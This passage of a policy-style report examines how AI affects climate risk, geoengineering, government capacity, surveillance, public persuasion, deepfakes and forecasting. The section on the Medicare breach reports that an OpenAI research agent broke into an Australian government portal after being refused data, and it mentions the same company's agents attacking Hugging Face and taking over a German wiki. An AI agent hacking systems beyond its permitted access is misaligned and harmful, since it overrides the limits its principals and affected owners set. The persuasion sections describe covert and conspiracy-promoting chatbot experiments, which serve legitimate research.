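To avoid a net increase in emissions, AI would have to cut the CO2 emitted per unit of economic output by about 28% in the milder version and 90% in the other. The model already includes assumed savings of 3 billion tonnes in 2035, midway between the IEA's estimate and a higher one by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues.

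These results depend heavily on assuming that governments do very little about climate change. The model's average carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and reaches only about $43 by 2100, and emissions climb to 62 billion tonnes a year even without AI. The world is doing better than the model assumes. *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that the IEA thinks CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025, though researchers at the Global Carbon Project warn that clean energy isn't yet growing fast enough to guarantee a lasting decline.

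With the best climate policy, however, emissions in the model's industrial-revolution version fall to zero by 2100, whereas without AI about a quarter would remain. This fits Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument that richer societies will pay more for safety, provided that governments act on that preference. AI could make such policies harder to pass by spreading false claims about the climate, or easier by making clean energy cheaper.

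### From emissions to catastrophic warming

Warming is roughly proportional to the total CO2 that people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that each trillion tonnes causes about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. An extra 0.2 billion tonnes a year from 2030 to 2100 would total 14 billion tonnes and warm the world by about 0.006°C. Achieving all 1.4 billion tonnes of the IEA's savings every year from 2035 to 2100 would prevent about 0.04°C of warming.

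Catastrophic climate risk depends more on the small chance of extreme warming than on the average expected warming. Warming could be much greater than expected because the climate may be more sensitive to CO2 than the best estimate, and because thawing ground could release more CO2 and methane. A small shift in average warming can change the chance of extreme warming by a larger proportion.

Evans reports that, according to the IEA, the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2.4°C is the average of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8°C.

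| Effect of AI | Change in average warming | Chance of more than 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3% |
| Growth of data centres to 2030 | +0.006°C | 2.3% |
| All the IEA's potential savings | −0.04°C | 2.0% |
| Growth like earlier computing | +0.1°C | 3.0% |
| Growth like an industrial revolution | +0.8°C | 16% |

AI's electricity use hardly changes the tail, but faster growth could change it considerably if governments let emissions grow too. The last two rows are only rough estimates, because they combine Ye and colleagues' warming figures with a cooler world than the one in their model. Ye and colleagues couldn't measure the tail because their model fixes climate sensitivity at its central value.

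Ord estimates the existential risk from climate change at 0.1%. If AI raised that risk by a third, in line with the fourth row, it would add about 0.03 percentage points, a tenth of what it would add by raising the risk from engineered pandemics by 10%. The climate effect could be about ten times larger if it included the strain that warming puts on governments, which Ord guesses adds as much as one percentage point of risk.

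AI can also reduce the harm from a given amount of warming. Ye and colleagues mention AI weather and flood forecasting, and estimate that AI could at best reduce the damage caused by 3°C of warming from 3.1% to 1.8% of economic output. This is a large benefit, but it concerns ordinary losses. Flood warnings, for example, give people time to leave but can't replace the harvests of a country that has become too hot to farm.

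### Why slow accumulation matters

Because CO2 accumulates slowly, the order in which AI's harms and benefits arrive matters much less than it does for pandemics. If AI's annual savings of 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 came five years late, the world would emit an extra 7 billion tonnes and warm by about an additional 0.003°C. Governments can also see emissions rising and respond over many years, whereas a president may have only minutes to judge a missile warning.

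AI's effect on emissions depends on the total from all users, because even the worst one adds almost nothing. In biosecurity, one person with a chatbot could start a pandemic, so safety depends on stopping the most dangerous users.

But slow accumulation also makes mistakes hard to undo. Much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries, so ending emissions would roughly stop the warming but not reverse it. Some changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet, may become unstoppable past a certain temperature, and nobody knows exactly where those thresholds are.

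### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight back into space, could cool the planet quickly. The best-known proposal is to have aircraft spray tiny particles high in the atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did something similar and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. Solar geoengineering would leave the CO2 in the air and do almost nothing to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It could still be valuable insurance in case the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive to CO2, because it would work within a few years.

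AI could greatly speed up research on spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. A conventional climate model can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, whereas an AI model trained on its results could compare thousands of spraying plans in the same time. Its predictions of long-term effects, which matter most, would be the least reliable, because nobody has sprayed particles for decades and there are no real records to check them against. Effects on rainfall in particular regions are especially hard to predict.

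Cheaper research could also make it easier for one country to start geoengineering alone. An early programme might cost a few billion dollars a year, which dozens of governments could afford, and a country suffering from deadly heat might not wait for others to agree. Suppose ten governments each study the idea, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one government makes this mistake is about 40%. Better AI models could lower the 5%, but they could also increase the number of governments able to plan a programme. If a drought followed, its victims might blame the spraying whether or not it was responsible, and between nuclear-armed neighbours that blame could be more dangerous than the drought. RAND has also considered the use of geoengineering as a deliberate attack.

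Suddenly stopping the spraying would also be dangerous. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so they need constant replacement. If a programme had been offsetting 1°C of warming and then ended, most of that warming could return within about a decade, several times faster than the world is warming now. Farmers and wildlife would have far less time to adapt. Other countries could restart the spraying within months if they had suitable aircraft ready, so a short interruption would probably do little harm. But a nuclear war or a severe pandemic might leave nobody able to restart it, and the survivors would face rapid warming while trying to recover.

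## Governments' ability to prevent and respond to catastrophes

State capacity is a government's ability to find out what is happening, decide what to do and carry out the decision. It depends on public consent, because no government has enough police to make a whole population stay at home or accept a vaccine. AI could strengthen or weaken each of these abilities, which would change the risk from several hazards at once.

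### One outbreak, step by step

Suppose an unfamiliar virus starts spreading in a city. Three hospitals each see two or three unusual cases of pneumonia, too few to worry the staff at any one of them. An AI system that read all three hospitals' records could notice the cluster, though officials might ignore its warning if it had already raised too many false alarms.

In a pandemic, a health minister may have to decide whether to close schools. AI could compare hundreds of versions of the policy overnight and check which are legal. But how much schooling to give up to prevent a death is a political question, and a minister who can't follow the analysis may accept the trade-off built into it without noticing.

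To contain an outbreak, a city may need to trace contacts, deliver tests and pay people who stay at home. AI could write letters in forty languages and process claims for sick pay. If it wrongly rejected many of those claims, some infected people would go to work.

The public also has to cooperate, and a loss of trust can cancel out other gains. Suppose contact tracers find 60% of the people exposed to a virus, and 70% of those agree to isolate, so 42% of exposed people isolate. If AI analysis of phone records helped tracers find 80%, but people resented it and only 50% of those found agreed to isolate, the share of exposed people isolating would fall to 40%.

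### Prevention and response

Governments prevent catastrophes mainly through inspection, licensing and enforcement. Once a catastrophe has begun, they need logistics, a way to allocate scarce supplies, and clear communication. AI helps with some of these more than others.

AI can help governments prevent catastrophes by helping them choose whom to inspect. Suppose a country has 1,000 laboratories, ten of them dangerously careless, and its inspectors visit 100 a year. If they choose at random, they will find an average of one careless laboratory a year. If an AI ranking made them four times as likely to visit each careless laboratory, they would find an average of four.

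Governments would still have to act on an AI model's warnings. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field test in India of a model that looked for fake firms set up for tax fraud. Inspectors confirmed that firms it flagged didn't exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

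Responding to a catastrophe depends more on things AI can't supply. AI can work out where to send 10,000 doses of a drug, but someone must already have bought the drug and hired the drivers. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) explains that such preparation tends to be underfunded because everyone benefits a little from it, while the cost falls on whoever pays. Mengesha finds the same neglect in AI companies' safety policies, which concentrate on testing models and restricting their use, and give little attention to how companies and governments would work together if those measures failed.

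Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file in advance what they would do in a given scenario. Officials would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Older fields offer models. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for countries to report dangerous outbreaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an incident.

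### A state that is too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues worry that AI could leave the state either too weak or too strong for a society to stay free. They draw on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty survives only while the state and society keep each other in balance. A state too weak to keep order or provide basic services is an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and one strong enough to suppress society is a "despotic Leviathan". New technology can upset the balance, and Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to do so in three ways.

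AI could affect how well governments prevent and respond to catastrophes by taking over decisions that now need an official's judgement. It might make some of these decisions more fairly. For example, simple software led the US tax agency to audit many low-income families, because their returns were the easiest to check automatically. A more capable system could check the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI system for a bad decision, and a model shared by many agencies could repeat the same error in all of them.

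AI could also change how agencies are organised. Bullock and colleagues expect more "system-level" bureaucracies, in which central software makes the decisions and few officials deal with the public. Such an agency could handle a sudden surge of cases during a disaster, but a very small number of people could control it because fewer officials would be in a position to object.

AI could also change how citizens give feedback to their governments. Researchers are experimenting with "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens' preferences that could comment on policies or even vote on the citizens' behalf. Governments could use the twins to learn much more about what people want, but anyone who tampered with them could distort the results.

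AI may spread to companies, citizens and criminals faster than to governments. It could help people evade regulation by building false identities and financial structures too intricate for officials to untangle. Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) describes a scenario for the 2030s in which AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, tax audits collapse, and regulators can enforce only a small fraction of their rules. People turn to private companies for security and safety checks, until the American government is little more than a collection of contracts. The essay argues that this could raise existential risk indirectly, by ruining institutions before the world most needs them.

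The argument is theoretical and mostly concerns AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of mental work. AI could also make the same government too strong in one way and too weak in another, whereas the image of a corridor suggests that a state can leave on only one side. Because cameras and software are easier to buy than nurses are to train, a government could become very good at finding its critics but remain bad at vaccinating people. Its local officials might also hide an outbreak for fear of punishment.

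### Surveillance as protection and threat

Bostrom considered surveillance as a remedy for a "vulnerable world", one where advancing technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless governments become much better at preventing it. Such surveillance could stop a biological attack before it starts, but it could also help a government entrench itself.

Suppose five people in a country of 50 million are planning such an attack, and an AI system monitors everyone's messages and purchases. The system flags 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would probably flag all five, along with about 50,000 innocent people. At ten hours per case, investigating them all would take roughly 300 investigators a year. A government could afford that, so the surveillance might well work. But only one in 10,000 suspects would be guilty, and the government would have a permanent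 system for reading everyone's messages.

Permanent oppression is itself an existential catastrophe, so its risk should be added to the risk from pandemics. If surveillance cut Ord's 3.3% estimate of existential risk from engineered pandemics by a third, it would remove 1.1 percentage points of risk. Total existential risk would still rise if surveillance increased the chance of permanent oppression by more than that. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect.

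AI increases the danger of mass surveillance because watching a population used to require many people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff, and many more informers, to watch 16 million people. Any of them could refuse an order, leak a file or take pity on a neighbour. Software could do much of that work, leaving far fewer people in a position to object.

Cheap monitoring would also let governments strictly enforce laws that they now enforce loosely. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which had to recall driving software in 2022 because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police mostly let them. Strict enforcement would be welcome for laboratory safety rules, but many laws, including those on protests, are tolerable partly because officials use discretion in enforcing them.

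A government can reduce the trade-off between safety and privacy by monitoring dangerous materials instead of the whole population. Screening orders for synthetic DNA affects only the people who buy it, and testing sewage for viruses needn't identify anybody. Bullock and colleagues also recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, such as analysing encrypted data without seeing the underlying records. These would stop a curious official from reading someone's messages. They offer less protection against a government that later changes the rules, so independent courts and legislatures would still have to limit what a monitoring system may look for.

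### What trials in government have measured

The measured results of AI in government are so far much smaller than governments expect. A British minister said in May that digital reform could bring gains of up to £45 billion a year, including £36 billion from simplifying and automating services (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026).

Several trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word and Outlook. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared British officials who had Copilot with colleagues who didn't, and summarises an earlier trial across 12 departments. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) relied mainly on users' diaries. Two other trials were randomised. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025)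 gave staff at the Central Bank of Ireland two typical office tasks. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for officials in Colorado who decide unemployment benefit claims.

| Trial | Size | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve British departments | 20,000 staff | None | 26 minutes a day saved, by users' own estimates |
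| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 licences | Colleagues without Copilot, not randomised | 19 minutes a day saved, from staff surveys |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | A few interviews and observed tasks | Small time savings, no evidence of higher productivity |
| Central Bank of Ireland | 143 staff | Randomised | Document task: quality up 17%, time improved by 34%. Data task: quality down 12% |
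| Colorado | Real past claims | Randomised | No gain in quality or speed |

A saving of 19 minutes is about 4% of a working day. Programmers in a British trial of AI coding assistants reported saving more, 56 minutes a day, though Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* notes that they may have counted some savings twice. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found Copilot useful for basic administration but of limited help with complex work.

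In the Colorado trial, the AI suggested follow-up questions for officials to ask claimants and their former employers. Officials liked it, and the questions were much better than those in past records. But officials in the trial who worked without the AI did just as well, so something else must have caused the improvement, perhaps the trial itself. If Magesh and colleagues had relied on past records and user satisfaction, they would have wrongly credited the AI with the improvement. The AI may still have made different officials' work more consistent, which matters to claimants whose benefits depend on who gets their case.

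Most of these trials used models that are well out of date, and the strongest systems of late 2026 would probably do better. But Colorado's claims data were too sensitive to leave the agency's computing environment, so Magesh and colleagues had to use open models that could run there. Governments with similar rules may be slow to benefit from the best commercial models.

Time savings are also a poor guide to how well a government would cope with a catastrophe. The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to central office staff but not to job centre staff, who would see more people in a crisis. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of American unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90% to 52%. The Colorado trial left out claims from the height of the pandemic, so it didn't test whether AI would have helped with the surge in claims.

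### From pilots to routine use

Small pilots can miss harms that appear in routine use. In 2013 Michigan introduced software to detect fraudulent unemployment claims that falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. That system was much cruder than today's AI, but even a low error rate could still harm many people in a large program. If a tool wrongly rejected 1% of claims, a pilot with 200 claims would produce about two mistakes, which evaluators might overlook. In the first year of the pandemic, 46 million Americans relied on unemployment benefits. An error affecting 1% of them would have left 460,000 people without money they were owed, when the government most needed them to stay at home.

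Government agencies sometimes adopt AI before they have published evidence on how well it works. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, nine months before it published its evaluation of the paid version. In 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that the UK may be deploying AI in public services faster than it can evaluate or govern it (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). Eichler (2026) reports in *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* that most of the studies the institute reviewed focused narrowly on savings of time or money.

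Some government use of AI never goes through a pilot. In March 2025 a contractor for the agency that handles disaster recovery in New South Wales put a spreadsheet about flood victims into ChatGPT without permission. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and included people's names, according to teiss' *NSW Reconstruction Authority reports data breach*. An expert quoted in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* says that many British officials use ChatGPT on their own phones. A ban is hard to enforce in an emergency, when staff are overworked and have ChatGPT on their phones, so providing a safe alternative beforehand may protect a government better.

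### The Medicare breach

Governments depend on AI companies to tell them what the companies' AI systems are doing. In September 2026, for example, Australia learned from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had broken into a government website three months earlier.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

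| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet identified the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had an email about it, but the prime minister's office didn't know |

The harm seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent is not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But Hollingworth reports that three other government systems may also have been affected (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). The harm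 could have been much greater, since Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach. The company was responsible for about 83 of the 92 days, but the government's nine days would also be a serious delay in a fast-growing outbreak. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and, after a weekend, confirmed the weakness on the fifth day.

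A legal deadline would have fixed only part of this. If OpenAI had been required to report within a day of identifying the breach, Australia would have heard four weeks sooner. But the deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI identified the breach, or solved the problem of sending an email that nobody was expecting. A plan filed in Mengesha's registry might have given OpenAI a contact to telephone.

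Companies can also be slow to notice or acknowledge their own incidents. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI didn't notice its agent's attack on the AI company Hugging Face until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. After OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, the company confirmed the incident only once the news agency Reuters had revealed it (Nolan, 2026).

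Governments need their own experts partly so that they can question what companies tell them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* bases its other recommendations on this expertise, because without it policy would become "reactive and dependent on external actors". Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself, which gives the government a source of information besides the companies. But tests of released models would probably have missed the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was running internally. A government would need access to company logs or better monitoring of its own websites to catch such a case.

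### Skilled staff and faster attackers

Reliance on AI could gradually erode the skills that officials need to check it. Magesh and colleagues mention a Californian benefits official who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years because the rules are so complicated. If AI does the work that junior officials now learn from, an agency may have few experienced people left when the AI fails or a new kind of crisis arrives. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, one participant in an Australian government trial worries that Copilot could leave staff without deep knowledge of their subjects, and others worry about becoming dependent on a single supplier.

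Automation bias makes lost skills more dangerous. The Department for Business and Trade found that Copilot sometimes gave users false information and that they checked its work inconsistently. At the Irish central bank, AI lowered the quality of work on the data task, perhaps because some staff trusted wrong answers. Requiring a person to approve each decision does little good if that person has too many cases to consider each one carefully. The Federation of American Scientists likewise argues that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can exercise judgement. An agency could test how well its staff check the AI's output by inserting known mistakes and counting how many they catch.

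Attackers are getting faster. After the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, highlighted both the opportunities and risks of AI agents in cybersecurity. Services Australia checked its inbox once a day, which is too slow if an attacker can find and exploit a flaw within hours. Even if defenders use AI to find the flaw first, they may need several people's approval to change an agency's software, a delay attackers don't face. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that bad actors will outpace governments if they adopt AI too slowly, but that adopting it too quickly risks harmful surveillance and mistakes.

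### Whether weak states gain the most

Optimists reply that cheap expertise should help weak states most. An AI system that can do an epidemiologist's analysis would help a country with three epidemiologists much more than one with 3,000. The same system could draft laws, translate health advice and help a nurse in a remote clinic recognise an unusual disease, and it would cost far less than training specialists for ten years.

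There is only indirect evidence on whether AI would help weaker agencies. If AI did make officials' work more consistent in Colorado, it may have helped weaker officials catch up, and it might do the same for weaker agencies. The Indian tax case suggests otherwise, because the department failed to act on the AI's good analysis. The other trials took place in Ireland, Britain, Australia and the United States, whose governments already have reliable electricity, digital records and trained staff.

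AI expertise helps weak states most where expertise is the main thing they lack, but many also lack vehicles, laboratories and money for salaries. Suppose two poor countries each have enough analysts to assess 20 suspected outbreaks a month. One has field teams that could investigate 100, and the other has teams for only ten. If AI could assess 500 reports a month, the first country could investigate 100 outbreaks instead of 20. The second would still investigate ten, though it could choose them better.

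Rich countries may also adopt AI sooner and buy better systems, which would widen the gap. Public trust and political institutions matter too. In the Foundation for American Innovation's scenario, high-trust countries with ministerial governments reform quickly, while lawsuits, procurement rules and the Senate filibuster hold back the United States. If something went wrong, a poor country that relied on a foreign AI company might also wait longer for an answer than a larger customer would. Albanese, for example, could complain directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

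Helping weak states would do a lot for everyone else's safety, because a pandemic can start wherever officials miss an outbreak. Suppose nine countries each miss 5% of dangerous outbreaks, a tenth country misses 50%, and each country has one outbreak. Together they would miss 0.95 outbreaks on average. Halving the miss rate in all nine stronger countries would cut that number by 0.225, while halving it in the weak country alone would cut it by 0.25. A donor trying to reduce pandemic risk could therefore do more by paying for AI, field teams and laboratories in that one country than by improving detection in the other nine.

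## What publics and leaders believe during a crisis

A government can detect an outbreak early and still fail to contain it if people don't believe its warnings. AI now influences what people believe through the algorithms that choose what they see on social media, the chatbots that answer their questions, and the image and video generators that can make convincing fakes. Leaders see the same fakes and can consult the same chatbots.

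### From belief to catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that bad information can worsen pandemics, nuclear risk and climate change, because the public's actions affect how severe each becomes. In a pandemic, AI could change what people believe about a vaccine, which would change how many take it and therefore how far the virus spreads. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others.

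| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI changes beliefs | Many randomised experiments |
| Changed beliefs alter behaviour | A few experiments with low stakes, such as small donations |
| Changed beliefs alter votes | Mostly what people say they would do |
| Behaviour changes how far a virus spreads | Strong evidence from epidemiology |
| AI changes leaders' choices in a crisis | Inferred |
| AI makes a catastrophe more or less likely through beliefs | Inferred |

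It is hard to isolate AI's effect on what people believed about Covid-19 vaccines. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to waves of anti-vaccine conspiracy theories on social media, where AI systems promote posts that hold people's attention. But chatbots played no part in the first vaccination campaigns, which began nearly two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Older media also mattered. In early 2021 the most viewed link on Facebook in the United States was a newspaper story about a doctor who died after a Covid-19 vaccination. Readers shared the story, and an algorithm helped determine how many others saw it.

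To measure the algorithm's contribution, researchers would need to know how many people would have seen such stories without it and how many of them would then have behaved differently. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen estimate neither number, so they argue for a link between AI and vaccination without measuring it.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. About 4,000 people rated their agreement with British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person, and then rated the proposals again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

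| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

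AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the coached debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People could barely tell when their partner made false claims.

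AI changed behaviour as well as opinions. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But giving away a few pence is very different from accepting a vaccine or leaving home during an emergency.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even a temporary change could do harm in a pandemic, since someone who refuses a vaccine in the worst month may catch the virus before changing their mind.

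Election studies also find that AI can persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that AI models moved opinion more than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that chats of about six minutes moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

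### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began.

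For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% range −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth as large as the open one.

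This is partly because 40% of the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. Those who did usually saw only a brief mention, which persuaded them much less than a whole conversation would have. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

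An emergency would remove one of these obstacles. During an outbreak, a chatbot wouldn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, because many people would ask it about symptoms and vaccines. But a company that slanted answers to so many people would also be more likely to get caught, because outside auditors could ask the same questions and compare the replies.

The difference between 1 point and 21 points could matter enormously in an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects three others when no one is vaccinated, and vaccination completely prevents transmission.

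| Share of people vaccinated | New infections per case | New cases in the tenth round, per original case |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 66% (1 point lower) | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 46% (21 points lower) | 1.62 | About 125 |

This assumes that a one-point change in opinion changes vaccination by one point, which is probably a large overestimate. Still, the one-point drop turns a slowly shrinking outbreak into a slowly growing one. Small effects on belief matter most when a society is already close to such a threshold.

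### Correcting false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This effect is somewhat larger than the change in opinion from open conversation in their own study. *Just the Facts* (2026) attributes such reductions mainly to relevant counterevidence rather than to rapport or storytelling.

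False beliefs are harder to correct early in a crisis, because little evidence exists yet. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within 11 days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with AI reduced belief in the participant's chosen conspiracy theory by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and it worked better than a list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

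It was less clear whether the benefits lasted. People who had discussed the Trump shooting with the AI were less suspicious about a second attempt on his life two months later. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a church attack that took place two and a half weeks after his assassination.

AI can also promote conspiracy theories roughly as well as it corrects them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it.

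| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary version | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate information | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

A single instruction removed most of the harm and kept most of the benefit. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. When the AI had misled people, a second conversation that corrected its claims left them believing the theory less than they had before the first. Outside an experiment, the harder problem is getting people to have that second conversation, since someone who distrusts the authorities may also distrust a chatbot that agrees with them.

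### Fabricated evidence and the liar's dividend

Fabricated evidence can convince people of events that never happened. In July 2026, CNA's *AI造假戰爭影片逼真 俄羅斯藉此動搖烏克蘭士氣* reported that increasingly realistic Russian AI videos showed Ukrainian soldiers as demoralised in order to influence Ukrainians and their allies. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake.

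The more fakes people see, the easier it becomes to dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers call the benefit to people with something to hide the "liar's dividend". *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) opens with US strikes that hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026, and argues that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented facts with lasting doubt. *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"; Vlachakis, 2026) describes other cases in which people rejected genuine videos.

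What fakes and denials could do depends on how long a crisis lasts.

| Length | Fabricated evidence | Liar's dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, such as a missile warning | A faked recording seems to confirm a false alarm | A leader ignores a rival's genuine message that a launch was a mistake |
| Weeks, such as an outbreak | Faked footage shows people collapsing after vaccination | The public dismisses real footage of overcrowded hospitals |
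| Decades, such as climate change | Forged emails suggest that scientists invented their data | A company dismisses its own leaked documents as forgeries |

In a crisis lasting minutes, public opinion hardly matters and nobody has time to investigate a recording. Protections have to be in place beforehand, such as a line between two governments that lets each verify who is speaking. An outbreak leaves time to correct false claims, and the experiments after the two shootings suggest that AI could help with this in the first days. Climate change unfolds over decades, so investigators can expose almost any individual forgery, and the readings from thousands of independent thermometers are hard to fake. The greater danger over that time is that people grow tired of checking and stop believing anybody. These scenarios are all inferred from how people respond to fakes in calmer conditions.

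### Forecasts for leaders

AI could help leaders judge what will happen next. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also thinks some AI systems may be relying on prediction-market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

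A live contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, but the best AI now forecasts about as well as the best people on questions like these.

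Leaders in a crisis ask conditional questions, such as how many lives they would save by closing the border tomorrow. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists forecasts of this kind among the remaining challenges for AI. They are hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. A new kind of crisis might also have no prediction market for an AI to consult.

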